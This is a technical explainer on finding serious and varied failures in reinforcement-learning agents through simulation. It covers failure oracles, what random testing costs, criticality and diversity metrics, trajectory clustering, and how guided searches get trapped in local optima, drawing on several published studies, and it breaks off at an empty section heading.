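# Generating test scenarios for decision-making agents: finding failures that are both serious and varied

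## What is being searched, and why random testing is not enough

A decision-making agent is a program that picks one action after another as a situation unfolds, for example to steer a car, keep a two-legged robot upright, or advise an aircraft to turn. Before deployment, testers run the agent in a simulator, where a crash uses up only computing time. Scenario generation creates the situations for these tests. Testers look for situations in which the agent fails, because engineers can repair only the failures they know about. They also want the failures to differ, because engineers learn almost nothing new from the thousandth copy of the same collision. The methods come from software testing, aviation and road safety, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

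### A controller and an intruder

For example, a drone with a collision-avoidance controller might meet an intruding aircraft flying at the same height. At every time step, the controller receives the intruder's position and both aircraft's speeds, then issues one of five commands: stay on course, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right. The controller is the agent under test, and the simulated sky with the intruder in it is the environment. A scenario is one way for the encounter to begin, defined here by the intruder's distance, bearing, heading and speed. All combinations of these four numbers make up the scenario parameter space. One run of the agent in one scenario produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of both aircraft's positions and speeds.

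To decide whether a trajectory counts as a failure, the tester needs a rule, called an oracle. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives one for aircraft, which defines a near mid-air collision as a horizontal separation below 500 feet and a vertical separation below 100 feet at the same moment. The environment also returns a reward after every step, which is high while the drone keeps clear and on course and low when it strays or the gap closes. A run with a closest approach of 510 feet passes the oracle but has a low total reward, which a tester can use to distinguish it from a run in which the drone stayed well clear.

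Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state and yields a reward. The chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, and earlier history makes no difference. (That is why speed has to be part of the state: two aircraft at the same point with different speeds have different futures.) In the notation of Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, the process is a tuple ⟨S, A, R, T⟩:

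- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- R : S × A → ℝ is the reward function.
- T : S × A × S → [0, 1] is the transition function, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The agent under test is a policy π, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much later rewards count.

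If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the starting state x fixes the whole trajectory τ(x), so rerunning from x reproduces any failure. Often the outcome also depends on chance. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write it as c(x, Z), where x is the part the experimenter sets and Z is randomness that the experimenter can neither observe nor control. Each scenario then has a probability of failure, and one run without a failure does not show that the scenario is safe.

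### The search problem

Most methods in this field treat the agent as a black box, meaning the tester can run it and watch what it does but draws no conclusions from its inner workings. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that engineers can formally verify properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

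With N adjustable parameters, each between a lower bound aᵢ and an upper bound bᵢ, the scenario parameter space is the box X = [a₁, b₁] × … × [a_N, b_N]. Let O(τ) equal 1 if the oracle classes trajectory τ as a failure and 0 otherwise. A scenario x is critical if O(τ(x)) = 1. The tester has a policy π, a simulator, an oracle O and a test budget of B runs, and chooses scenarios x₁, x₂, …, x_B one at a time, each in the light of the earlier results. The output is the set

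C = { xᵢ : O(τ(xᵢ)) = 1 },

and the tester wants both the size of C and its diversity D(C), by some stated measure, to be large. These are two objectives, so there is in general no single best answer. Nine hundred variants of one late left turn and fifty quite different collisions are both respectable results, and which is worth more depends on whether the engineers want to map one defect or list them all.

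The oracle can check for failures other than collisions. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) counts a scenario as critical if the agent fails its task or exceeds the maximum number of attempts allowed.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

Corso and colleagues' survey distinguishes three easily confused goals. In its formulation, the tester controls a series of disturbances x, such as gusts or another driver's braking, and a model p(x) gives the likelihood of each series in the real environment.

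- Falsification asks for any x that makes the system violate its safety specification.
- Most-likely failure analysis asks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that do.
- Failure probability estimation asks for a number, P = E[1{failure}], the expected share of runs that fail when disturbances occur at their natural rates.

For the drone, falsification might return an intruder that swerves towards it at every step. Most-likely failure analysis might return an ordinary crossing with one badly timed turn. The estimated failure probability might be two in 100,000 encounters.

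An experiment in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) shows how much the first two goals can conflict. A simulated car turns left at a T-junction while another driver occasionally speeds up, slows down or signals falsely. The share of runs ending in a collision rose from 0.8% when these disturbances occurred at their modelled rates to 5% when all were equally likely. But the average log-likelihood of the disturbances in those collisions (closer to zero means more likely) fell from −0.31 to −5.29. With five vehicles, the collision rate rose from 0.11% to 3.3% and the log-likelihood fell from −0.44 to −7.37. A tester who only counted collisions would therefore prefer equal probabilities, and would find many accidents that rarely happen. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer argue that no driving agent can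 avoid every possible accident, so the likely ones deserve attention first. Their modelled rates were a guess, made without driving data.

Building a diverse set of critical scenarios is closest to falsification, repeated many times to find failures that differ from one another. It does not measure the probability of failure. If 400 of the 1,000 runs in a directed search fail, that does not mean the agent has a 40% failure rate, because the search favors scenarios where failure is likely. Estimating risk from these results requires correcting for how the search chose its scenarios. Variety still matters for that estimate. Uesato and colleagues point out that a failure search can stop at a single failure, while an efficient estimate of risk has to draw on all the ways the agent can fail.

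### What random testing costs

The simplest search draws scenarios at random and runs them. Suppose each independent run fails with probability p. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

For p = 1 in 10,000 that is 29,956 runs, or about 30,000.

| Failure probability | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure | At one second a run | At one minute a run |
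|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5 weeks | 5.7 years |

A hundred machines would cut the three weeks to five hours, but the total computing bill would stay the same, and the tester would still have only one failure. Collecting a hundred failures at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes a million runs on average, which is twelve days at a second each and almost two years at a minute each. Rarer kinds of failure take even longer to find. If one kind makes up a hundredth of all failures, its probability is 1 in a million, and the last row of the table applies to it.

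Some real simulators take less than one second per run, and others take more. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) reports how many scenarios its testing tool ran in twelve hours, which works out to about 0.3 seconds per scenario for an aircraft-avoidance network and 12 to 14 seconds for self-driving agents in a detailed city simulator. These figures include the tool's own overhead, so they overstate the simulation time. At 12 seconds a run, the 30,000 runs would take a little over four days.

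Uesato and colleagues measured the problem on trained agents. One controlled a simulated humanoid body that had to stay standing, and in the median case it fell once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing even one fall required more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training had used, and the expected wait for the first fall was 77 hours. A search guided by a learned predictor of failure found a fall in six minutes, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor. Estimating the probability of a fall takes more episodes than seeing one. Random sampling needed about 510,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. The team also compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller by random testing, but 36 never failed, so the test gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

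That last result is dangerous in practice because a clean record is easy to misread. Thirty thousand runs without a failure support only the claim that p is below about 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying.

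Failures become even harder to find at random as the number of parameters grows. When a tester draws uniformly from the box X, p is the share of the box's volume in which the agent fails, which does not by itself measure real-world risk. A failure region that spans half the range of every parameter fills 1/16 of the box with 4 parameters, but only 1/32,768 with 15. Real cases are milder because not every parameter matters to every failure, but the share still tends to shrink as parameters are added.

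Random testing can cover a wide range of scenarios. Chu and colleagues divided the parameter space of an aircraft-avoidance task into cells and found that random testing covered 303 of them, compared with 135 for their own guided method and 98 for a rival method. However, the guided method found 2.7 times as many critical scenarios as random testing. On a walking robot, random testing also covered the fewest cells, with 110 compared with 151 for the guided method and 123 for the rival.

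### Which failures count

If the drone starts 400 feet from the intruder, the oracle reports a failure before the controller has issued a command, so we learn nothing about the controller. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash as a defect of the agent only if the scenario is valid, meaning that it could occur, and solvable, meaning that an optimal policy starting from the same state would never crash.

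Solvability is hard to check in general, since proving that some policy could have escaped may be as hard as building that policy. Testers instead use restrictions that make an escape plausible. For the driving simulator, Pang and colleagues reason that the tested car starts at rest and the other vehicles will not cause a crash, so it can always avoid one by stopping. This guarantee is rather weak because it doesn't show that the car could reach its destination without crashing.

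A likelihood model is another way to discount unfair failures, but it can give a different answer from the solvability rule. In one of the five-vehicle collisions that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer found, an approaching car turned its signal on but drove straight ahead, and the tested car pulled out in front of it. The agent is at fault under the solvability rule, because a more patient driver would have waited. The likelihood rule instead weights the failure by how often drivers signal falsely, which the experimenters set at one chance in a thousand per time step.

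Validity is also the main reason many testers change only the initial state. If a tester moves the intruder half a mile in the middle of a run, no real aircraft could fly the resulting trajectory. Pang and colleagues avoid this by changing only the initial state and letting the simulator's dynamics produce every later state, which keeps each state consistent with the one before it.

They also tested whether a momentary wrong decision is a useful sign of failure, as some methods for testing image classifiers assume. In 1,000 ten-second drives, they forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. Forcing 1% of the frames caused no collisions, and forcing half caused collisions in 11.5% of the drives. Trained agents recover from brief errors, which is a good argument for an oracle that checks for crashes and falls.

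A tester who varies only the initial state cannot find failures that depend on an event halfway through a run, unless that event can be written into the starting parameters. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, used an example very like the drone, in which two aircraft are on a collision course and a series of observation errors may mislead a controller into a collision. To search for such a series, the tester must choose a disturbance at every step, and the search space grows quickly. With seven possible disturbances for each of four other drivers, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had 2,401 combinations per time step. They reduced this to 28 by letting only one driver deviate at a time.

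### Four standard testbeds

The same few simulated tasks recur throughout this literature.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and the drone above is a simplified version of it. The original looks up its advice in a large table, but testers usually use a smaller version made of 45 neural networks. A scenario sets the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and a collision is a failure. Pang and colleagues kept all speeds below 1,100 feet per second, within the system's normal range.

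In Cooperative Navigation (Coop Navi), three agents trained together by reinforcement learning must reach a set of landmarks without colliding with one another. A scenario sets the agents' starting positions, and a collision between them is a failure.

BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot, seen from the side, that has to cross ground with steps, pits and stumps. The scenario is the sequence of terrain types, and the robot fails if it falls. To keep the courses passable, Pang and colleagues left the first 20 frames flat and put a flat stretch between any two hurdles.

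CARLA is a driving simulator with city streets and traffic. Testers have used it on agents trained by reinforcement learning (RLCARLA in Chu and colleagues' labels) and agents trained to imitate expert drivers (ILCARLA). In Pang and colleagues' version, a scenario sets the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and the agent fails if its car hits another vehicle or a building. The direction each vehicle takes at a junction is random, and Mazouni and Gotlieb found no way to control this fully, so a failure in CARLA may not recur when the scenario is replayed.

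| Testbed | Scenario parameters (Mazouni and Gotlieb) | Test budget in runs (Chu and colleagues) | Rough seconds per scenario (from Pang and colleagues' counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 4 | 100,000 | 0.3 |
| Coop Navi | 12 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 15 | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| CARLA | 406 | 600 for each agent | 12 to 14 |

The task with the largest search space has the smallest testing budget. With 600 runs, a random tester would have only a 6% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. The agents in these benchmarks fail far more often than that, however. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested seven tasks, the four above and three simpler ones, and judged Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, the hardest to test. Its agent failed from about 0.5% of starting conditions, a rate at which 600 random runs give a 95% chance of finding a failure. With 5,000 runs per task, guided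 search found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks and matched it on Lunar Lander. So guidance usually helps even where random testing is practical, but the comparison is little evidence of how well it works on agents that fail once in 100,000 runs, where testers need it most.

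## How criticality and diversity are measured

A guided search needs a number to compare how close passing runs came to failure. A tester who wants varied failures also needs a number for how much the failures differ. Researchers use several formulas for each. Because a search optimizes a formula exactly as written, any flaw in the formula affects the scenarios it generates.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

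The crudest score is the oracle's pass/fail label. It gives a search no guidance until the first failure, because a near miss and a wide miss score the same. The label can also count harmless runs as failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for fuzz testing, which runs an agent on many altered inputs until it fails. In the paper's driving task, the agent fails if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps, so a cautious car stuck in traffic gets the same label as one that crashes.

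Impossible scenarios are also counted as failures. To exclude them, Kang and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure only if a second, independently trained agent succeeded in it. This is a practical substitute for proving that a scenario is solvable, but it discards every scenario in which both agents fail, including some that a better driver would survive. It also doesn't exclude the slow car's delay, since a faster second agent will show that the delay was avoidable.

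The run's total reward is a graded alternative, and testers treat low values as critical. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) plotted rewards across the parameter spaces of four tasks and found that reward guides a search well in some tasks and badly in others. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point per step for up to 500 steps. Every passing run scores 500, so the reward does not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. In Mountain Car, the agent loses one point per step until it drives out of a valley, so a low reward means only that it was slow.

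The oracle in that task checks for slowness, with a limit of 200 steps, and the reward guides the search well. MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues' tool, needed 96 runs on average to find its first failure, compared with 2,177 for random testing. On Cart Pole, however, MDPFuzz needed 2,341 runs, compared with 492 for random testing. On Lunar Lander, where some safe landings earned low rewards, three reward-guided tools needed 567 to 616 runs, compared with 533 for random testing.

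Chu and colleagues build a similar score from distance and speed:

J(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ (α f(dₜ) + β g(Δvₜ)) − Σ_{k∈F} λ.

Here f scores distance, g scores how well the agent keeps to its target speed, α and β are weights, and λ is the penalty for each violated constraint in the set F. A low J marks a critical run. A car that slows down for a pedestrian scores lower on g, so a hesitant run can be rated more critical than a fast near miss.

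Time to collision, a standard measure in road safety, leaves out the task and looks only at the danger. It divides the gap d by the closing speed v:

TTC(t) = d(t) / v(t), for v(t) > 0.

A run's score is the smallest time to collision it reaches. Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, so an intruder 900 feet away and closing at 300 feet per second is three seconds from impact. The formula assumes that both speeds stay constant, so it gives an infinite time to collision for a car two metres behind a lorry at the same speed, although the car would crash if the lorry braked even lightly. It also ignores severity. A car one metre away and closing at half a metre per second gets the same two seconds as a car 60 metres away and closing at 30 metres per second. The survey by Corso and colleagues lists the distance at closest approach as another common choice. This measure flags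 the car behind the lorry, but it also scores a slow drive past a parked car as a near miss.

For more complicated requirements, testers can use signal temporal logic, a formal language for properties of signals over time. They then compute the robustness ρ, which is the margin by which a run satisfies the requirement. For the rule against near mid-air collisions, with horizontal and vertical separations d_h and d_v in feet,

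ρ(τ) = minₜ max( d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100 ).

The formula takes the maximum because either separation is enough to keep the aircraft apart, and the minimum because ρ measures the worst moment of the encounter. A negative value means a violation. A drone that passes 510 feet from the intruder at the same height has ρ = 10.

As Corso and colleagues point out, variables with large values can dominate the result. Two aircraft 3,000 feet apart horizontally have a margin of 2,500 whether their heights differ by 90 feet or not at all, so bringing them level does not change the score. Slowness can also affect the score again. Suppose the drone must also come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the first 100 seconds. The margin of a joint requirement is the smaller of its two margins. A drone that circles safely and never gets closer to the goal than 3,000 feet scores −2,990, while a collision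 between level aircraft lowers the separation margin only to −100. A search for the lowest score would therefore mostly find drones that loiter.

Dividing each variable by its range puts the variables on a common scale, but the tester may not know the range in advance. The minimum and maximum also put kinks in ρ, which makes it harder to optimise, and the survey describes smoothed versions. It also describes another remedy, in which each variable is scored separately and a bandit algorithm chooses which score to lower next, learning by trial which choices work best.

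### Spread in the scenario parameter space

Chu and colleagues obtain their cell counts by cutting each parameter's range into equal intervals, which gives cells S₁, …, S_K, and counting the cells that contain at least one test:

cvg = Σᵢ 1( D(Sᵢ) > 0 ),

where D(Sᵢ) is the number of tests in cell i. The count includes tests that the agent passed, so it measures how widely a method looked. That is why random testing could lead on the aircraft task while finding far fewer failures. To measure the diversity of the failures, a tester has to count only the cells that contain one.

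The number of occupied cells depends on the grid. Suppose tool A finds failures at intruder bearings of 44, 46, 134 and 136 degrees, and tool B at 5, 50, 65 and 175. With cells 45 degrees wide, A's failures occupy four cells and B's occupy three. With cells 60 degrees wide, A's occupy two and B's still occupy three, so the ranking reverses. Choosing a grid is harder when there are many parameters. For the 15 parameters of BipedalWalker, even two intervals each give 32,768 cells. If 1,000 runs were spread evenly over the space, nearly every run would land in its own cell, and the score would be little more than a count of runs.

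The size of a failure region also affects how many cells it fills. Lin and colleagues plotted the failures of agents trained with eight algorithms and found two patterns, large blocks and isolated points. A block can fill dozens of cells even though all its failures may have one cause, while an isolated failure fills only one cell.

Mean pairwise distance needs no grid. For Q failing scenarios,

D̄ = 2 / (Q(Q − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖.

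The weakness of mean pairwise distance is that it favours extremes. If a parameter runs from 0 to 1, five failures at 0 and five at 1 have a mean distance of 0.56, while ten failures spaced evenly across the range have a mean distance of only 0.41. Chu and colleagues describe their distance score as a mean, but their printed formula divides by the number of failures, Q, where it should divide by Q(Q − 1). This multiplies the mean by Q − 1, so a tool that finds ten times as many failures scores about ten times higher even if they are no more spread out.

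A measure based on nearest neighbours notices the piles. Lin and colleagues estimate the entropy of a set of n scenarios with d parameters. Apart from constants, the estimate is

(d/n) · Σᵢ log εₖ(xᵢ),

where εₖ(xᵢ) is twice the distance from scenario xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour. Near copies make these distances small and pull the score down. The choice of k can matter a great deal. On a humanoid robot with 47 parameters, MDPFuzz scored −40.5 with k = 5, 2.4 with k = 10 and 14.7 with k = 20, while random testing stayed between 14.2 and 15.2. A likely reason is that the tool makes several small changes to each stored scenario, so the fifth-nearest neighbour is a near copy and the twentieth is not. With k = 5, MDPFuzz looks hopelessly repetitive, and with k = 20 it looks almost as varied as random testing.

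Some evidence suggests that this kind of spread makes a search less likely to miss failures. In the same experiments, a search that kept returning to areas near known failures found many failures but had low entropy. On Cart Pole, it missed the failures near the left edge of the cart's range, and Lin and colleagues report that extra runs did not easily fix this.

### Clustering the failing trajectories

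All these measures use only how a scenario begins. To measure diversity in the behaviour space, a tester has to compare trajectories. The simplest way is to average the distance between two trajectories over all time steps, but two identical swerves then count as different behaviours if one happens two seconds later. Some tools instead fit a probability density to past trajectories and treat a trajectory as new if it is improbable under that density.

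A tester could also count the states or situations visited, but this has two difficulties. Corso and colleagues note that no disturbance may be able to reach some states, so coverage can stay low however long testing continues. Coverage can also be lower for tests that put the system under more pressure. Franco-Vivo (2025) found this in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, which tested several kinds of simulated pedestrian on a 99-metre road. Each test ended as soon as a pedestrian stepped into the car's path at a point where the car could still avoid a collision. With few pedestrians on the road, the more capable ones caused more of these encounters but had lower situation coverage, because their tests stopped early. Franco-Vivo did not record whether the car passed the tests, so the study does not show how coverage relates to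 failures.

Clustering is more common for failures. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, use this procedure:

1. Run the scenarios and keep the trajectories that end in failure. For a parking agent and a self-driving car, the trajectory is the vehicle's position over time. For a humanoid robot, it is the vertical movement of the body.
2. Add zeros to the shorter trajectories until all have the same length.
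3. Reduce the dimensions by principal component analysis, which replaces hundreds of numbers per trajectory with a few combinations that carry most of the variation.
4. Group the results with K-means, an algorithm that divides points into K clusters around K centres. Repeat for larger values of K.
5. Choose K by the silhouette score, and accept a larger K only if it improves the score by at least 20%.
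6. Count the clusters that contain a failure, and calculate how evenly the failures are spread over them.

The silhouette score of a trajectory is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to the other trajectories in its cluster and b is its mean distance to the trajectories in the nearest other cluster. The score of a clustering is the average over all trajectories and cannot exceed 1. If a clustering with two clusters scores 0.50, one with three clusters replaces it only if it scores at least 0.60.

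The 20% rule prevents the algorithm from splitting clusters because of noise, but once a clustering scores above 0.83, no further split can qualify, since a 20% improvement would exceed the maximum score of 1. Failures that form two distant groups therefore stay as two clusters, even if each group contains several clear subtypes. The zeros added in step 2 can also separate failures that belong together. A crash at step 40 of a 200-step test ends in a long row of zeros, so the same mistake made early and late may fall into different clusters. A tester comparing two tools should pool the failures from both before clustering, or the two counts will come from different groupings.

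For step 6, Bartlett and colleagues use entropy. If a share pᵢ of the failures falls in cluster i, the normalised entropy is

H = −(1 / ln K) · Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is 0 if all failures share one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly. Take ten failures over five clusters. If they split 6-1-1-1-1, the sum is 0.6 × 0.511 + 4 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.23. Dividing by ln 5 = 1.61 gives 0.76. If they split 2-2-2-2-2, the entropy is 1. Both sets occupy five clusters, but in the first an engineer who picks failures at random will see the same kind more than half the time.

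The number of clusters changes this score too. If the algorithm had merged the four single failures into one cluster, the same ten failures would split 6-4 and score 0.97, so the coarser grouping would make them look more diverse. Entropy also doesn't measure how many failures were found, since five failures in five clusters score 1, as do 500 evenly spread failures. The score can be interpreted only alongside the number of clusters and the number of failures.

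### When scenarios and behaviours disagree

Scenarios that are far apart in the parameter space can lead to the same failure. If the robot in BipedalWalker falls at the third hurdle, the ground beyond it makes no difference, yet two courses that differ only there can be far apart. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle in the opposite lane that does not affect what the tested car does. It proposes comparing failures by cause, using a graph that links the scene and the car's action to the resulting violation. Moving the irrelevant vehicle then adds nothing to the diversity score. The approach depends on having the right causal graph.

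Nearly identical scenarios can also lead to different failures. Chu and colleagues warn that scenarios within one cell may produce very different behaviour. Kang and colleagues give the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly. For this reason, they count two crashes as "unique" if either the starting scenario or the trajectory differs. Bartlett and colleagues count only separate clusters of trajectories as unique. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found 11,945 unique crashes by the first definition, which fell into 13 clusters.

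Kang and colleagues clustered the scenarios and the trajectories of the crashes that six tools found in 12 hours. The tools were random testing; MDPFuzz; CureFuzz, which searches for unfamiliar states; G-Model, which generates scenarios with a diffusion model; SeqDivFuzz, which stops runs that resemble earlier ones; and QDFuzz, which keeps an archive of different behaviours. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

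| Tool | BipedalWalker: crashes | Scenario clusters | Trajectory clusters | CARLA: crashes | Scenario clusters | Trajectory clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
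| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz had the most varied scenarios but only two kinds of trajectory, while QDFuzz had the most varied trajectories and two kinds of scenario. Ranking by scenario diversity can also give the opposite order to ranking by trajectory diversity when a tester scores both by entropy, as happened with Bartlett and colleagues' driving agent.

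The cluster counts need some caution, though. On BipedalWalker, the three tools with more than 7,000 crashes have 13 to 16 trajectory clusters, while the three with about 1,000 or fewer have exactly two. The number of crashes alone may explain part of this difference. A tester could check this by clustering equally large samples of crashes from each tool. CARLA does not show the same pattern, since MDPFuzz has the most crashes there and the fewest trajectory clusters. The silhouette score is defined only for two or more clusters, so many of the 2.0s may be the lowest value the procedure can return. The count for SeqDivFuzz averaged 8.0, with a standard deviation across repetitions of 75% of the mean.

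### Do diverse failures come from different faults?

Engineers hope that different failures will lead them to different faults, the defects in an agent that cause it to fail. Faults are easier to define for image classifiers. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), for example, treats each pair of true and wrong labels as one fault type, so a classifier of the ten digits has 90 possible types. According to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), earlier work on image classifiers also found that geometrically diverse images exposed faults better than coverage of the network's internals did. The evidence for agents is less direct, because a robot that falls over has no wrong label to record.

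Researchers can assess the diversity of failures by inspecting them. In *Dynasto* (2026), a study of tests for automated driving, researchers clustered the failures and then watched the recordings to identify patterns such as unsafe lane changes. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes, using heat maps of how much each input contributed to the robot's decisions. In the two crashes from one cluster, the robot lost its support at low speed and fell forward. In the two from another, it fell backward. Four crashes are a small sample, and they claim only that the clusters reflect the diversity of crashes "to some degree".

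A stronger test of diversity is to retrain the agent on the crashes a tool finds. If those crashes come from varied faults, the retrained agent should be harder for every tool to break. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on each tool's crashes in turn and then ran all six tools again. Retraining on crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had the most varied scenarios, reduced the number of crashes every tool found, by 2% to 80%. Retraining on crashes from QDFuzz, which had the most varied trajectories, reduced the number for three tools and increased it for the other three, including a 31% increase for MDPFuzz.

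This seems to favour scenario diversity, but a separate check on 1,000 random scenarios does not support such a ranking. The original robot fell in 16 of them. It fell in 16 after training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes, 19 after training on QDFuzz's and 13 after training on MDPFuzz's. These counts are too close to show that one tool is better than another.

In the same study, the starting scenarios that led to crashes hardly overlapped between tools, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the tools uncover different behaviours. But when they trained a warning system on the last 25 steps before one tool's crashes, it classified runs from the other tools with 93% to 100% accuracy. The crashes must therefore have a good deal in common, at least near the end. The tools may be finding the same faults, or the last moments of a fall may just look alike whatever caused it.

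*FaultLens* (2026) provides cleaner evidence because it tests generated computer programs whose faults are known beforehand and belong to named families. It chose a suite of 32 tests without using one of the families, then measured how well the suite detected faults from that family. Suites chosen only for the number of faults they caught covered 84.6% of the combinations of environment and fault family, while suites chosen partly for diversity covered 94.9%. The diverse suites did at least as well on all eleven families, and diversity helped most with faults such as corrupted thresholds, which require tests across different cases or time periods. Diversity can therefore help expose unfamiliar faults, at least in programs, but there is no list of fault families for checking whether the same is true of trained agents.

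## How a search gets trapped in a local optimum

In most guided searches for failures, the tester runs a scenario, alters it slightly, runs the altered version, and keeps the more critical of the two. Progress stops at a local optimum, a scenario that no small change makes more critical, even though more critical or different failures exist elsewhere. Testers use the phrase "stuck in a local optimum" for two problems with different causes.

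### A near miss, or the same failure again

In the near-miss trap, the search never reaches a failure. Suppose it finds an encounter where the intruder comes within 510 feet of the drone, ten feet outside the limit. Any small change to the intruder's distance, bearing, heading or speed makes the drone turn slightly earlier and widens the gap. The search therefore rejects every change and uses its remaining tests around this one encounter. A fast intruder approaching from behind might hit the drone, but the search never tries one. The tester sees a long series of passed tests and may conclude that the controller is safe.

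In the repetition trap, the search reaches a failure and then keeps returning to it. A better criticality score would not help, because the score already correctly rates a collision as critical as a scenario can be. The search may therefore have found a global optimum rather than a local one. This trap is harder to notice because the number of failures keeps rising.

An experiment on a simulated walking robot shows that a search can succeed while exploring only a narrow range of behaviours. In *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search*, Templier, Grillotti and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of searching for a controller that makes the robot walk fast. An evolution strategy draws a batch of candidates around a central point and moves that point towards the best of them, while MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate for each kind of behaviour. The evolution strategy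 found the better controller, but all its good controllers made the robot walk in a similar way, and it never tried the behaviours furthest from them. This suits an engineer who needs one fast robot, but a tester looking for varied failures would have missed most of them.

### What causes each trap

The near-miss trap usually comes from combining greedy acceptance with small steps. A greedy search never keeps a less critical scenario, even temporarily, and small steps cannot jump over the less critical scenarios that surround a near miss. A local optimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which small improvements lead to it. If one basin is large, most searches end at its optimum, and *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) warns that the results may then come from a small part of the input space.

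The shape of the score matters too. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) describes two awkward shapes:

- A neutral landscape consists largely of plateaus, where a mutation changes the scenario but leaves the score the same. Cart Pole is an example, since every passing run scores 500. The search has no direction to follow and drifts.
- A rugged landscape has many local optima, and neighbouring scenarios have weakly related scores. This can happen when a tiny change in the intruder's position switches the drone from one command to another and alters the rest of the encounter.

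Even a smooth score can lead a search away from a failure, and researchers call such a score deceptive. Suppose that a nearby intruder causes a strong turn and passes at 600 feet, while one that starts further away causes a weak turn and passes at 900 feet. If the intruder starts further away still, the controller turns the wrong way and the aircraft collide. A greedy search that starts with the nearby intruder moves away from this collision, because reaching it would require going through scenarios with wider misses first.

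The repetition trap often comes from the seed pool, which fills with near copies of one success. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, reviews proofs of this for a simplified problem called TwoMax. Candidates are strings of n bits, and the score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. All ones and all zeros are therefore equally good peaks. The search picks a random string from its pool, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces one of the worst strings if the new one is at least as good. A small pool almost always loses one of the two peaks:

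1. One string reaches a peak first, say all zeros.
2. About 37% of mutations flip no bits, so exact copies of that string enter the pool. They push out lower-scoring strings, including those still climbing towards all ones.
3. Once only copies remain, the search can reach the other peak in one mutation only by flipping every bit at once. With 30 bits, the chance is 1 in 30³⁰, or about 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁴.

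Banning exact duplicates barely helps. Strings that differ from the peak by one bit still score higher than those on the other slope, so they fill a small pool instead. Removing only identical scenarios from a seed pool is likely to lead to the same problem, because a collision with the intruder one foot further left scores as well as the original.

Real searches do not always collapse in this way. *Dynasto* compared a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines stored scenarios, with random sampling for choosing the starting conditions of driving tests. The genetic algorithm found failures at least as varied as random sampling did, with slightly more clusters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

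### Two failure regions in a square

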